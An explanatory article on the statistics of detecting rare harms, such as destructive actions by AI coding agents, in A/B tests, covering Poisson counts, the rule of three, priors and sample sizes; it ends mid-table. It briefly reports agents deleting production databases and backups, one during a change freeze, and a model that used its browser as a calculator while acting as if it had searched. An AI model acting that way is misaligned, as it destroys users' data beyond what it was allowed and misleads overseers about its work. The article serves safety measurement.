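# Sample sizes needed to detect increases in rare harmful events in A/B tests

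## What an A/B test compares and what makes a harm rare

An A/B test is a randomised experiment on a live product. A company splits its users at random into two groups, gives one the current version and the other a new version, and compares their outcomes over the same period. Medicine has long used the same design, called a randomised controlled trial. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) describes technology companies that run hundreds of these tests every day on millions of users.

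Companies that sell AI agents also run A/B tests. An agent here is a language model that can use tools to run commands and change files. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in November 2025 that semantic search (finding code by its meaning) led users to keep more of the agent's code and complain less. According to AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, the A/B test found that users kept 2.6% more code in projects of at least 1,000 files when semantic search was on, and sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up messages when it was off.

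Those are small effects on frequent events. A company may instead want to know whether its new agent wipes a customer's database slightly more often than the old one did. If that happens once in a million tasks, the experimenter has to wait through millions of tasks before there are any wipes to compare.

### Two arms, a metric and a decision

Liu (2023), in *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement*, gives the example of a web shop that wants to know whether free delivery would increase purchases. The shop shows a banner offering free delivery to randomly chosen visitors and the old site to the rest, then compares the share of each group that buys. The groups are the arms of the test. The control arm gets the current version, and the treatment arm gets the new one. The share of visitors who buy is the metric.

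Random assignment matters because people who choose a product differ from people who don't. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) mentions that users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users run into more errors and also tend to stay, not because errors make customers loyal. Comparing destroyed files among early adopters of a new agent with those among everybody else would have the same problem, since early adopters may give the agent more work. A random split puts heavy users into both arms in nearly equal proportion, and running the arms at the same time exposes both to the same weekends, holidays and outages.

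An A/B test may show some metrics improving and others getting worse, and somebody then has to decide whether to launch. When Microsoft's search engine Bing tested extra links inside its advertisements, revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and user engagement fell. The team then showed fewer advertisements per search, which brought the effect on users back to neutral and still left a gain of tens of millions of dollars a year. Experimenters call a metric that must not get worse a guardrail, and the rate at which an agent destroys data is an obvious candidate. But the Bing team could make its trade only because the test detected the slower loading and the drop in engagement.

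### One in a million, then two

The running example is a coding agent. Its current version takes a destructive action in 1 of every million sessions, and its new version does so in 2 of every million. A session is one continuous piece of work by an agent for a user. A destructive action deletes or damages something of value without the user wanting it to.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Fortune (2025) describes an earlier case in which an agent made by the company Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

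The base rate, p0, is the share of sessions with the harm under the current version, here 1 in 1,000,000. The rate under the new version is p1, here 2 in 1,000,000. The absolute rise, p1 − p0, is one extra harm per million sessions. The rate ratio, p1/p0, is 2, so the harm is twice as common under the new version.

The remaining two terms, the false alarm rate and power, concern a test's errors. The false alarm rate, α, is the probability that a test shows a difference between versions that behave identically. Most teams accept 5%. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend checking it with an A/A test, in which both arms get the same version; about one in twenty such tests should show a difference. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. The usual choice is 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of missing a new version that is worse by that amount.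 Miller (2014), in *The Low Base Rate Problem*, insists on stating the size. This matters because the same test can have 80% power to detect a doubling and hardly any to detect a 10% increase.

One extra harm per million sessions can add up to thousands of harms a year if a product has enough traffic. OpenAI's head of Codex, the company's coding agent, confirmed in August 2026 that it had passed 20 million weekly users, according to Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. If each user started five sessions a week (an assumption, though a modest one for people who use the tool at work), there would be 100 million sessions a week. At that volume, the current version would destroy something 100 times a week and the new version 200 times, an increase of about 5,200 cases a year. Few of those cases would be as bad as PocketOS. Users couldn't notice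 the increase from their own experience because each of them would see so little of it.

Traffic changes quickly. Two months earlier, Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported just over 5 million weekly Codex users. At the same five sessions per user, a rate that caused 25 extra losses a week in June would cause 100 in August without any change in the agent.

### The same test with an ordinary metric

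Suppose the company also tracks how often the agent finishes its task, and the new version raises that rate from 50% to 51%. The standard formula for a yes-or-no metric, given in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023), requires about 39,200 sessions per arm for a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%. A product with 100 million sessions a week would collect enough for both arms in eight minutes. Kohavi and Longbotham would still run the test for at least a week to cover a full weekly cycle.

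Those 39,200 sessions are far too few to detect the increase in destructive actions. On average, the control arm would contain 0.04 destructive actions and the treatment arm 0.08, so most tests of this size would contain none.

In relative terms the harm changes far more than the completion rate does, since it doubles while completion goes up by a fiftieth. What makes it hard to detect is the absolute gap. One percentage point is 10,000 extra finished tasks per million sessions, against a single extra destroyed project. Miller's figures show how the burden grows as the base rate falls, for a relative rise of 10% each time:

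| Current rate | New rate | Subjects needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,567 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,313 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 157,697 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1,591,535 |

Each tenfold drop in the base rate requires roughly ten times as many subjects. Most websites already couldn't get enough subjects at Miller's lowest rate, one in a thousand, and the agent's base rate is one in a million. Detecting a doubling takes far fewer subjects than detecting a 10% rise, but that reduction falls far short of offsetting the increase from the lower base rate.

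Even for frequent events, a test can need more users than a company has if the change it is meant to detect is small enough. Larsen and colleagues describe a retailer with $50 billion in annual revenue that wants to detect a change of 0.02%, worth $10 million a year. The test would need 9.2 billion users in each arm, which is more than the world's population.

### A rate per what?

A rate such as "one in a million" is meaningful only if its unit is stated, and an agent's work can be counted in several units. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, study Codex by turns (a request and the work that follows from it), by threads (a series of turns in one workspace) and by users. A turn can be divided further into single actions or tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command.

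Published usage figures allow a rough conversion. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session with its agent Claude Code has about four turns, and each prompt sets off about ten actions. That makes some 40 actions per session. With five sessions per user and week, as before, the running example looks like this:

| Unit | Current version | New version |
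|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 20 million |
| One session (40 actions) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| One user for a week (5 sessions) | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One user for a year (260 sessions) | 1 in 3,850 | 1 in 1,920 |
| The whole product for a week (100 million sessions) | 100 harms | 200 harms |

If each of m actions has a small chance q of destroying something, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − q)^m, which is approximately m × q when q is as small as it is here. With 40 actions per session, the per-session chances in the table are therefore about 40 times the per-action chances.

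All the rows describe the same agent, but a reader who saw "1 in 40 million" in one document and "1 in 3,850" in another probably wouldn't realize it. The per-action figure also counts actions that cannot destroy anything, such as reading a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If that share also held for coding sessions, which is a guess, a session would contain 0.32 irreversible actions on average, and one harm per million sessions would be one per 320,000 irreversible actions.

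The choice of unit can change the result of a test. Suppose the new version works for longer on its own and takes 80 actions per session instead of 40, with the same risk in each action. The rate of harm per session doubles, while the rate per action stays the same. Which rate should count depends on how much work gets done in the longer sessions. If one new session does the work of two old ones, users lose no more projects for the same amount of work. If the extra actions accomplish nothing, users lose more projects for the same amount of work.

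Harm per user can also rise while harm per session stays flat, if people like the new version and start more sessions with it. Zhou and colleagues assume in their session-level formula that the new version does not change the number of sessions per user. They advise testing that number as a separate metric when behaviour may change a lot.

For a coding agent, the session is a sensible compromise because a user starts it and usually has one project at stake in it. But sessions can't always be identified. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but has no reliable way to group requests from customers' own agents, so it counted tool calls for those agents. A sample of tool calls gives extra weight to long workflows. Parallel work also blurs the boundary between sessions. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point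 each week. Under the definition above, three agents count as three sessions, even if they all work in the same folder and one of them deletes it.

### Counting rare events

Once the unit stands, the result of each arm is a count of harms. The usual model for such a count is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many times a rare event occurs in a large number of trials. If an arm has n sessions and each carries the risk p, the expected number of harms is λ = n × p, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

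P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Strictly, the number of events in a series of yes-or-no trials follows the binomial distribution, but when p is one in a million, the Poisson distribution is indistinguishable from it in practice. The Poisson is also simpler, because it depends on n and p only through their product, λ. Its variance equals its mean, λ, so the standard deviation of a count, which measures its typical scatter, is the square root of λ. The binomial variance, n × p × (1 − p), is almost the same because 1 − p is 0.999999.

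That square root causes most of the difficulty. Companies often begin a test with a small share of traffic to catch gross errors early. One per cent of 100 million sessions is a million. In a million sessions, the new version would cause two destructive actions on average and the current version one. But the current version will show none in 37% of such weeks, one in another 37%, and two or more in 26%. The new version will show none in 14%. With a million sessions in each arm, the worse version produces the higher count in only 61% of tests. The counts tie in 21%, and the safer version looks worse in 18%.

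With a hundred times as many sessions, the two versions' likely counts no longer overlap. If a version averages 100 harms per 100 million sessions, its count has a standard deviation of 10 and will fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 weeks out of 20. For a version that averages 200, the range is about 172 to 228.

The model assumes that harms are independent and occur at a constant rate. Independence means that a harm in one session doesn't change the probability of a harm in another. A firm that gives all its agents the same password to its production database violates this assumption, because all its sessions share the same danger. A constant rate means that p stays the same throughout the test. Changing the agent's instructions halfway through would violate this assumption, and an influx of new users who give the agent different work might too.

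The total number of harmful events across many independent sessions closely follows a Poisson distribution, even if some sessions are riskier than others, as long as each session's risk is small. λ is the sum of the individual risks. If the risk rises or falls for many sessions together, the counts have a standard deviation larger than the square root of λ, and a sample size calculated from the Poisson model is too small.

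## What it means to see no harm at all: the rule of three

Suppose the new agent has run for a million sessions and nobody has found a destructive action. The estimated rate is then zero, which is hard to believe of an agent with permission to delete files. Under the Poisson model described earlier, 14% of such runs would have no harms even if the true rate were 2 per million sessions. A run with no harms does rule out high rates, and a short calculation gives the upper limit.

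### From a clean record to an upper limit

If each session carries the risk p, it passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent sessions all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability shrinks as p grows. The usual convention discards every rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still standing solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The exact solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if no event occurs in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. The Poisson formula gives the same result, because P(0) = e^(−λ) falls to 0.05 when λ is 2.996, which means that an arm averaging about three harms will have none about 5% of the time.

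| Clean trials | Exact 95% limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.996 per million | 3 per million |

Doctors know the rule from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". The exact limit behind it is older, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces it to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule as an approximation for more than 30 trials. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations with no major blood vessel injuries and got upper limits from 0.4% (about 750 patients) to 12% (about 25 patients). They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call an operation the method of choice based on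 one such series.

Replacing 0.05 with a different tolerated error changes the constant to 2.3 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Reaching 99% confidence instead of 95% therefore takes about 50% more sessions. Some tables use 3.7 for 95%. Bland's *Detecting a single event* does so because it computes a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% error at the upper end.

The 95% is the chance that an agent with a harm rate of 3/n would have caused at least one harm in n sessions. Many texts wrongly describe it as the probability that this agent's rate is below 3/n. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

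### What a million clean sessions leave open

In the running example, seeing no harm in a million sessions gives an upper limit of 3 harms per million. The current version's rate of 1 per million and the new version's rate of 2 per million are both below that limit, so the result rules out neither. It also doesn't rule out a rate of 3 per million, which would mean 300 destroyed projects a week on a product with 100 million weekly sessions.

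A team that wants to claim a rate below 1 harmful event per million sessions needs 3 million sessions with no harmful events. An agent whose true rate is 1 per million has only a 5% chance of producing them. For an 80% chance, the agent's true rate must be about one thirteenth of the limit the team wants to establish. The current version, at about 1 per million, would therefore have an 80% chance of passing only if the claim were "below 13 per million".

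The limit applies to a rate, but people sometimes read it as a forecast of the next count, so that a million observations with no harms would imply at most three harms in the next million. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that this forecast deserves between 87.5% and 93.75% confidence, because the next count varies around its mean. They suggest four as the limit for a future count.

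The rule of three assumes that no harm occurred in any of the n sessions and that the sessions are independent. Published evaluations of AI models don't always meet these conditions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report results at or near zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, so it is weak evidence about other tasks, however many attempts were made. Anthropic counted tasks, each of which allowed 30 attempts. A result reported only as "0%" may also include some harms, since 4 harms in 1,000 sessions round to 0%. Reviewers of drug trials also have to judge whether a reported zero is reliable, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, and for how long. If nobody checks whether the agent's deletions were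 wanted, even a million sessions without a complaint don't show that every deletion was wanted.

A more basic weakness of small test sets is that, when harms are rare, a clean result barely favours the safer of two agents. In 10,000 test sessions, an agent that causes 1 harm per million sessions would show none 99% of the time, and an agent that causes 2 per million would show none 98% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalises this into a theorem. For any number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a result of zero harms is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The measured harm rate depends on what the scorer counts. A stricter scorer who also flags borderline behaviour will find more events and may lift the rate above that threshold, but the test then measures something milder.

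Products often put a safeguard between the agent and the data, such as a filter that blocks dangerous commands. If the agent and the filter have each passed a million tests, the upper limit on each one's failure rate is 3 per million. Multiplying these limits to get 9 in a trillion is valid only if the agent and the filter fail independently, and an unusual command may get past both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a 2020 result that doesn't assume independence. In this case it gives a limit of 3 divided by 2 million, or 1.5 per million, the same as 2 million clean tests of the whole product would give.

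### Planning to see at least one harm

The same equation has a second use that people easily confuse with the first. Beasley and Tamura, in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards* (2019), keep the two apart. After a clean record, n is known and the equation yields a limit on p. Before a test, the experimenter can instead suppose a rate p and ask how many sessions would give a 95% chance of at least one harm. The answer is

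n = 3/p

*Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (Onakpoya, 2017) gives the standard medical example. If a drug harms 1 patient in 1,000, a trial needs 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For the same chance, the current version of the agent, at 1 harm per million sessions, needs 3 million sessions, and the new version, at 2 per million, needs 1.5 million. A 99% chance would take 4.6 million sessions for the current version and 2.3 million for the new one.

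Running 1/p sessions produces one harm on average, but leaves a large chance of seeing none. Graves (2025), in a tutorial based on Bland's text, calculates this chance for an event that affects 1% of patients. A study of 100 people would have no cases 36.6% of the time.

A single case also leaves the rate very uncertain. If the 3 million sessions contain exactly one destructive action, the 95% upper limit is 1.6 per million and the corresponding lower limit is about 1 in 58 million. A survey had found adverse reactions to motherwort injection, a Chinese medicine, in 0.079% of patients. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* calculates that about 3,800 participants would probably yield one reaction. The study's designers chose 20,000 instead, which would yield about 16 reactions at the survey's rate, because they wanted to estimate the rate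 and look for risk factors.

### When an audit needs several cases

The formula 3/p assumes that someone will recognise the first harm when it happens. That may be reasonable for a wiped database, but a subtler harm can look like an odd accident until several similar cases have turned up. If auditors notice a harm only after m cases, the experimenter needs enough sessions to make fewer than m cases unlikely. The probability of fewer than m cases is the sum of the Poisson probabilities of 0 to m − 1 cases.

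| Cases the audit needs (m) | Expected cases for a 95% chance | Expected cases for a 99.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 20.0 |

Dividing a table entry by the harm rate gives the number of sessions needed. If harm occurs in 1 session per million and an audit needs ten cases to detect it, the audit must cover 15.7 million sessions to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

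OpenAI used a calculation of this kind for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues mostly test a way to forecast misbehaviour before release. They also publicly preregistered, before looking at the data, the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT above a certain rate after release. The sample was about 700,000 items of real traffic from between 7 and 21 days after release.

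The threshold rests on two assumptions. Williams and colleagues suppose that their audit finds every new kind of misbehaviour with at least 10 cases in the sample, and that there are at most 10 new kinds. They accept a total error of 0.05, meaning a 5% chance that one or more kinds above the threshold slip through. The chance that at least one of ten things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is enough to allow each kind an error of 0.05/10 = 0.005. The detectable rate θ then solves

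P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 items at rate θ) = 0.005

The solution, 20 expected cases, is in the last row of the table above. Dividing this by 700,000 gives 2.86 per 100,000, or about 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in the sample, which supports the hypothesis under the two assumptions.

If the audit could spot a single case and had only one kind to look for, the rule of three would give a detectable rate of 0.43 per 100,000. Most of the gap between that and the audit's actual detectable rate comes from needing ten cases. The number of possible kinds matters much less, since twenty kinds instead of ten would raise the required expected count only from 20 to about 21. If the audit needed 50 cases, the detectable rate would be 10 per 100,000. The evidence that ten are enough is thin. A retrospective audit did catch one new behaviour in an earlier model, which used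 its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. But that behaviour was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited.

The detectable rate is also far above the running example's rate of 1 harm per million sessions. With about four turns per session, that is 1 harm per 4 million turns. If each item is one turn, a sample of 700,000 items would contain 0.2 such harms on average, and the same audit would need 80 million items to detect harms at that rate.

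### From a limit to an estimate

Somebody who wants to know the likely rate needs an estimate rather than an upper limit. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate after n trials without an event. Their example is a hospital that had complications with 0.4% of feeding tubes, changed its procedure, and then inserted 125 tubes without a complication. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4%, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.32%, which they take to indicate a reduction in risk. The data hardly support that conclusion, because at the old rate the hospital would still have had about a 61% chance of seeing no complications in 125 tubes. Applied to a million sessions without harm, the formula gives 0.4 harms per million, so the current version of the agent would appear to have improved on its own rate in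 any week that happened to have no harms.

A Bayesian analysis makes the assumptions behind an estimate explicit. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before the test, and combines it with the data to produce a posterior, which describes which rates are plausible afterwards. For yes-or-no events, the usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which is equivalent to having already seen *a* harms in *a* + *b* sessions. After *n* sessions without harm, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* + *n*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

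Statisticians have proposed several priors for people who claim to know nothing. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) puts more weight near the two ends. Informative priors use actual knowledge, for instance about the previous version of the agent. A million clean sessions then lead to these results, in harms per million:

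| Prior | Mean after the test | 95% of the posterior lies below |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Worth 1 harm in 1 million sessions | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Worth 10 harms in 10 million sessions | 0.9 | 1.4 |

With the uniform prior, the limit agrees with the rule of three, and here it can correctly be read as a probability statement about the rate. Tuyl and colleagues count this agreement in the uniform prior's favour. But the Jeffreys prior is also meant to be neutral, and it gives a limit more than a third lower. In *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, Kerman (2011) finds that supposedly neutral priors distort results most when the number of events is small, and zero events is the extreme case.

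Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), conclude that analysts should use what they know. They also object to cautious limits because a limit that is cautious on its own can make a later calculation less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit of 3/13,000 for the false-positive rate gives a probability below 2% that Casey had the disorder. With a prior based on expert opinion, Winkler and colleagues got an expected false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a probability of 5.3%.

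The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose the current version has run a million sessions without causing harm, and the team records 3 per million as a cautious base rate. A new version that causes 2 harmful events in its first million sessions will look like an improvement. The inflated base rate would also make the team underestimate how many sessions a comparison needs.

In both cases the error comes from using a limit where the calculation needs an estimate. A team can use an estimate in the calculation and still report the limit. Informative priors can also mislead. Winkler and colleagues also analyse an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a contrast agent used in X-ray imaging. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below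 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the expected risk drops to 0.022%, a seventh of what it was, even though the old agent would have caused no serious reactions in that many patients 78% of the time. The expected risk drops this far because the prior, a beta distribution with a = 0.042, gives about two chances in three that the new agent's risk is below one in a million, which few radiologists would have agreed to if asked directly.

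A strong prior that the new version resembles the old one assumes much of what the A/B test is meant to find out. The count of harmful events, the number of sessions and the rule-of-three limit are a safer basis for claims to customers or regulators, because nobody has to accept the company's prior. The company needs the whole posterior for its own launch decision, and it should check whether another reasonable prior would change that decision.

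### No harm in either arm

Suppose both arms of an A/B test have n sessions and neither contains a destructive action. In the running example, this would happen 74% of the time with 100,000 sessions per arm, even though the new version is twice as dangerous.

The probability of seeing no harm in either arm is e^(−n(p0 + p1)). For a given rise d = p1 − p0, this probability is highest when p0 is zero, where it equals e^(−nd). It falls to 5% when d is 3/n. Seeing no harm in either arm therefore limits the absolute rise to 3/n at 95% confidence, the same limit as for one arm alone. By symmetry, it also limits a fall to 3/n. With 100,000 sessions per arm, the new version could cause up to 30 more harms per million sessions than the old one, or up to 30 fewer.

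When neither arm records a harmful event, the data set no upper limit on the rate ratio. The new version could be a thousand times as dangerous as the old one, and both arms could still record no harm if both rates were low enough. Analysts sometimes avoid dividing zero by zero by adding a small constant to each count. Williams and colleagues add half a case when they compare rates, to keep the ratios finite. If both arms have no events and are the same size, the resulting ratio is exactly 1, which looks like evidence of no change but comes entirely from the added halves. Unequal arms make the distortion worse. If the control arm has a million sessions and the treatment arm has 100,000, all without harm, the adjusted rates are 0.5 and 5 per million, so the new version appears ten times as dangerous.

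### Why seeing a harm does not show an increase

Onakpoya's figure of 3,000 patients applies only to harms that do not normally occur without the drug. A single case of such a harm is strong evidence that the drug caused it. The same would be true of an agent that did something no earlier version had done, which is why OpenAI's threshold applies to new kinds of misbehaviour.

When the harm also occurs without the treatment, a study needs a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study that planned to include 1,250 patients given the painkiller methoxyflurane. Finding no liver problems in that group would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the designers expected some liver problems whatever painkiller the patients received, so they added a control group of similar size.

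Destructive actions by coding agents belong to this second kind, because the current version already causes them. In 3 million sessions, the current version would cause three on average and the new version six, so the chance of at least one is 95% for the current version and 99.8% for the new one. Seeing at least one is therefore almost no evidence about which version is worse. The number of destructive actions is slightly more informative, but even five in the new arm would be weak evidence, because an agent with the old rate causes five or more in 3 million sessions 18% of the time. That calculation also assumes that the team knows the old rate exactly, whereas in an A/B test it has only another small count from the control arm.

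## Comparing two small rates

An A/B test of a rare harm produces two small counts, both subject to chance. If the treatment arm has 20 more harms than the control arm, the team needs to know how often two equally harmful versions would differ by that much. The Poisson model gives that probability, and the sample-size formula follows from it.

### From the variance of a count to a sample size

Suppose each arm has n sessions. The control arm then has n × p0 harms on average and the treatment arm has n × p1, so the average gap between the two counts is n × (p1 − p0). The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. Because the two counts are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances, n × (p0 + p1), and its standard deviation is √(n × (p0 + p1)).

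If the two versions are equally harmful, the gap averages zero and, with more than a handful of harms, follows the normal distribution closely enough for planning. A normal variable lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean 5% of the time, so a team that reports a difference only when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard deviations in either direction has a false alarm rate of 5%. Statisticians write 1.96 as z_α/2 because half of the false alarm rate, α, comes from each direction. The team doesn't know the true standard deviation, but can estimate it well with the square root of the total number of harms in both arms.

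For 80% power, the gap must pass that line in 80% of tests when the new version really is worse. A normal variable stays above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so the average gap has to lie 0.84 standard deviations beyond the line. This 0.84 is z_β. Together the two requirements give

n × (p1 − p0) = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √(n × (p0 + p1))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of sessions per arm:

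n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (p0 + p1) / (p1 − p0)²

The first factor is 7.85 with the usual error rates. Gu, Ng and colleagues derive the same result in the same way in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, but their more general form also covers arms of different sizes.

In the running example, p0 is 1 per million and p1 is 2 per million, so

n = 7.85 × 0.000003 / 0.000001² ≈ 23.5 million

The test needs about 23.5 million sessions per arm, or 47 million in all. The control arm will have about 24 harms and the treatment arm about 47. The gap between them averages 23.5, with a standard deviation of 8.4, and the team reports a difference when the gap exceeds about 16.5. Roughly 70 users are harmed during such a test, about 24 of whom would not have been if everyone had stayed on the current version.

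The formula for yes-or-no metrics that gave 39,200 sessions for the completion rate gives almost the same number here. Zhou and colleagues' version has one extra factor, 1 minus the average of the two rates, which lowers the result by 35 sessions when the rates are one and two in a million. Their rule of thumb, 16 times the variance of a single observation divided by the squared difference, gives 24 million. The extra factor matters more at higher rates. In an example from Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 8% to 4%. The full formula requires 553 patients per group, and the Poisson version, which omits that factor, requires 589.

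Choosing different error rates changes only the first factor. For example, a one-sided test for an increase lowers the significance threshold from 1.96 to 1.64 standard deviations.

| False alarm rate | Power | First factor | Sessions per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, one-sided | 80% | 6.18 | 18.5 million |
| 5%, two-sided | 80% | 7.85 | 23.5 million |
| 5%, two-sided | 90% | 10.51 | 31.5 million |
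| 1%, two-sided | 80% | 11.68 | 35.0 million |

### The number of harms decides

The formula becomes more useful once it counts harms instead of sessions. Writing R for the rate ratio and multiplying both sides by p0 gives the number of harms to expect in the control arm:

n × p0 = 7.85 × (R + 1) / (R − 1)²

The base rate does not appear on the right-hand side. The number of harms the test needs therefore depends on the rate ratio and not on the base rate, which only affects how many sessions it takes to observe them. Detecting a doubling takes about 70 harms whether the base rate is one in a thousand sessions or one in a million. At one in a thousand, that requires 23,500 sessions per arm.

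| Rate ratio | Harms in control | Harms in treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,648 | 1,813 | 3,461 |
| 1.2 | 432 | 518 | 950 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 118 | 196 |
| 2 | 24 | 47 | 71 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 31 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 12 |

This also explains why Miller's sample sizes grow tenfold, not a hundredfold, with each tenfold drop in the base rate. For a given ratio between the two rates, the rise also shrinks tenfold. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the rise, so this alone would make it a hundred times larger, but the variance shrinks tenfold too, which reduces the factor to ten. Win-Vector Blog's *Sample size and power for rare events* makes the same point about advertising, where a team that ignores the shrinking variance will plan far too large a sample.

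Columbia University's notes, which draw on the statistician Gerald van Belle's rules of thumb, contain a version that is easy to do in one's head. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever its mean. From this it follows that a test has about 80% power when the square roots of the two expected counts differ by 2. For a doubling, that means 23.3 harms in control and 46.6 in treatment. (Columbia University prints 25 for the control group in this case, apparently because somebody rounded √2 to 1.4.)

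A team with fixed traffic can use the rule to work out how large an increase it can detect. If the control arm is expected to have 100 harms, the treatment arm must average (10 + 2)² = 144 harms, an increase of 44%, for the test to detect the difference reliably. With 25 harms in control, the treatment arm must average 49, nearly twice as many. With 4, it must average 16, four times as many.

Van Belle also gives a "rule of 50" for a treatment that halves a rare risk. His derivation gives 47 events in the arm with the higher rate, as in the running example, and he rounds up to 50. Columbia University states the rule as 50 events in each arm, which can't be right because halving the risk would leave about 25 events in the other arm.

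Simulations support the claim that power depends more on the number of events than on the total sample size. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, generated data sets in which a measured characteristic differed by 0.3 standard deviations between observations with and without a rare event, and checked how often standard tests found the link in 1,000 repetitions per setting. With 50 events, enlarging the sample from 1,000 to 20,000 observations raised the power of the ordinary correlation test only from 54% to 56%. With the sample fixed at 20,000, increasing the number of events from 50 to 100 raised the power from 56% to 85%, and with 500 events the test detected the link in every repetition.

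These simulations don't reproduce an A/B test, in which the characteristic would be the test arm. For two Poisson counts the result is exact, because only the product of n and p matters. The simulations did include an exception. With 100 observations, 50 of them events, power was just 33% because observations without the event were as scarce as those with it, which won't happen in a test for a one-in-a-million harm.

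### The conditional test

The normal approximation is doubtful when an arm has only a few harmful events. Przyborowski and Wilenski published a test in 1940 that doesn't use this approximation. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) describes their test as by far the most common method for this problem.

The test compares only the number of harms in each arm. If the arms are the same size and the versions are equally harmful, each harm is equally likely to fall in either arm, so the split follows the same probabilities as tossing a fair coin once per harm. The test doesn't require knowing the base rate because it takes the total number of harms as given, which is why statisticians call it conditional.

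Suppose the control arm has no harms and the treatment arm has five. Five tosses of a fair coin all come up heads with probability 1/2⁵, or 3.1%. That is below 5%, so a one-sided test reports an increase. A two-sided test also has to allow for five tails, which doubles the probability to 6.3%, and it reports nothing. With six harms against none, the two-sided probability is 3.1%. Against a clean control arm, then, the treatment arm needs five harms for a one-sided result and six for a two-sided one. If the control arm has harms of its own, the requirement rises:

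| Harms in control | Treatment needs (one-sided) | Treatment needs (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
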